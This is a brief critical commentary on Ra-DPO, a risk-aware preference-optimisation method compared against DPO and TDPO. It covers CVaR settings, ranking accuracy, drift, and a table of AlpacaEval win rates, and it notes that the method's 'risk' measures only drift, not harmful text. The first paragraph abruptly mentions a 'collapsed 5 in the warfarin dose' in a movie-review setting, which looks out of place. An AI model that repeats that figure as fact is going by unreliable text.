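The change from TDPO may be small. The reported CVaR settings for movie reviews range from 0.95 to 0.99. If these are the share of outcomes in the tail, as in Zhao and colleagues' definition, CVaR is close to an ordinary average. For the collapsed "5" in the warfarin dose, the CVaR term at 0.95 would then be 2.44, compared with 2.47 for the TDPO term.

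On movie reviews, Ra-DPO ranked preferred responses above rejected ones about as accurately as TDPO or better, with less drift. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, its second version, which blocks part of the gradient as TDPO2 does, almost always had both higher accuracy and less drift. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of a fixed opponent on AlpacaEval. These are the length-adjusted win rates:

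| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 44.7% |
| TDPO1 | 53.0% |
| TDPO2 | 52.2% |
| Ra-DPO1 | 53.9% |
| Ra-DPO2 | 55.7% |

TDPO already accounted for most of the gain over DPO, and the risk measure added between 1 and 3.5 points. The paper names GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent in one place and a 12-billion-parameter open model in another. The open model is much more plausible, since the trained models had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

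"Risk" in Ra-DPO means drift from the reference model, and the experiments measure drift and general quality. If training did not change the probabilities, the measured risk is zero, no matter how harmful the text is.
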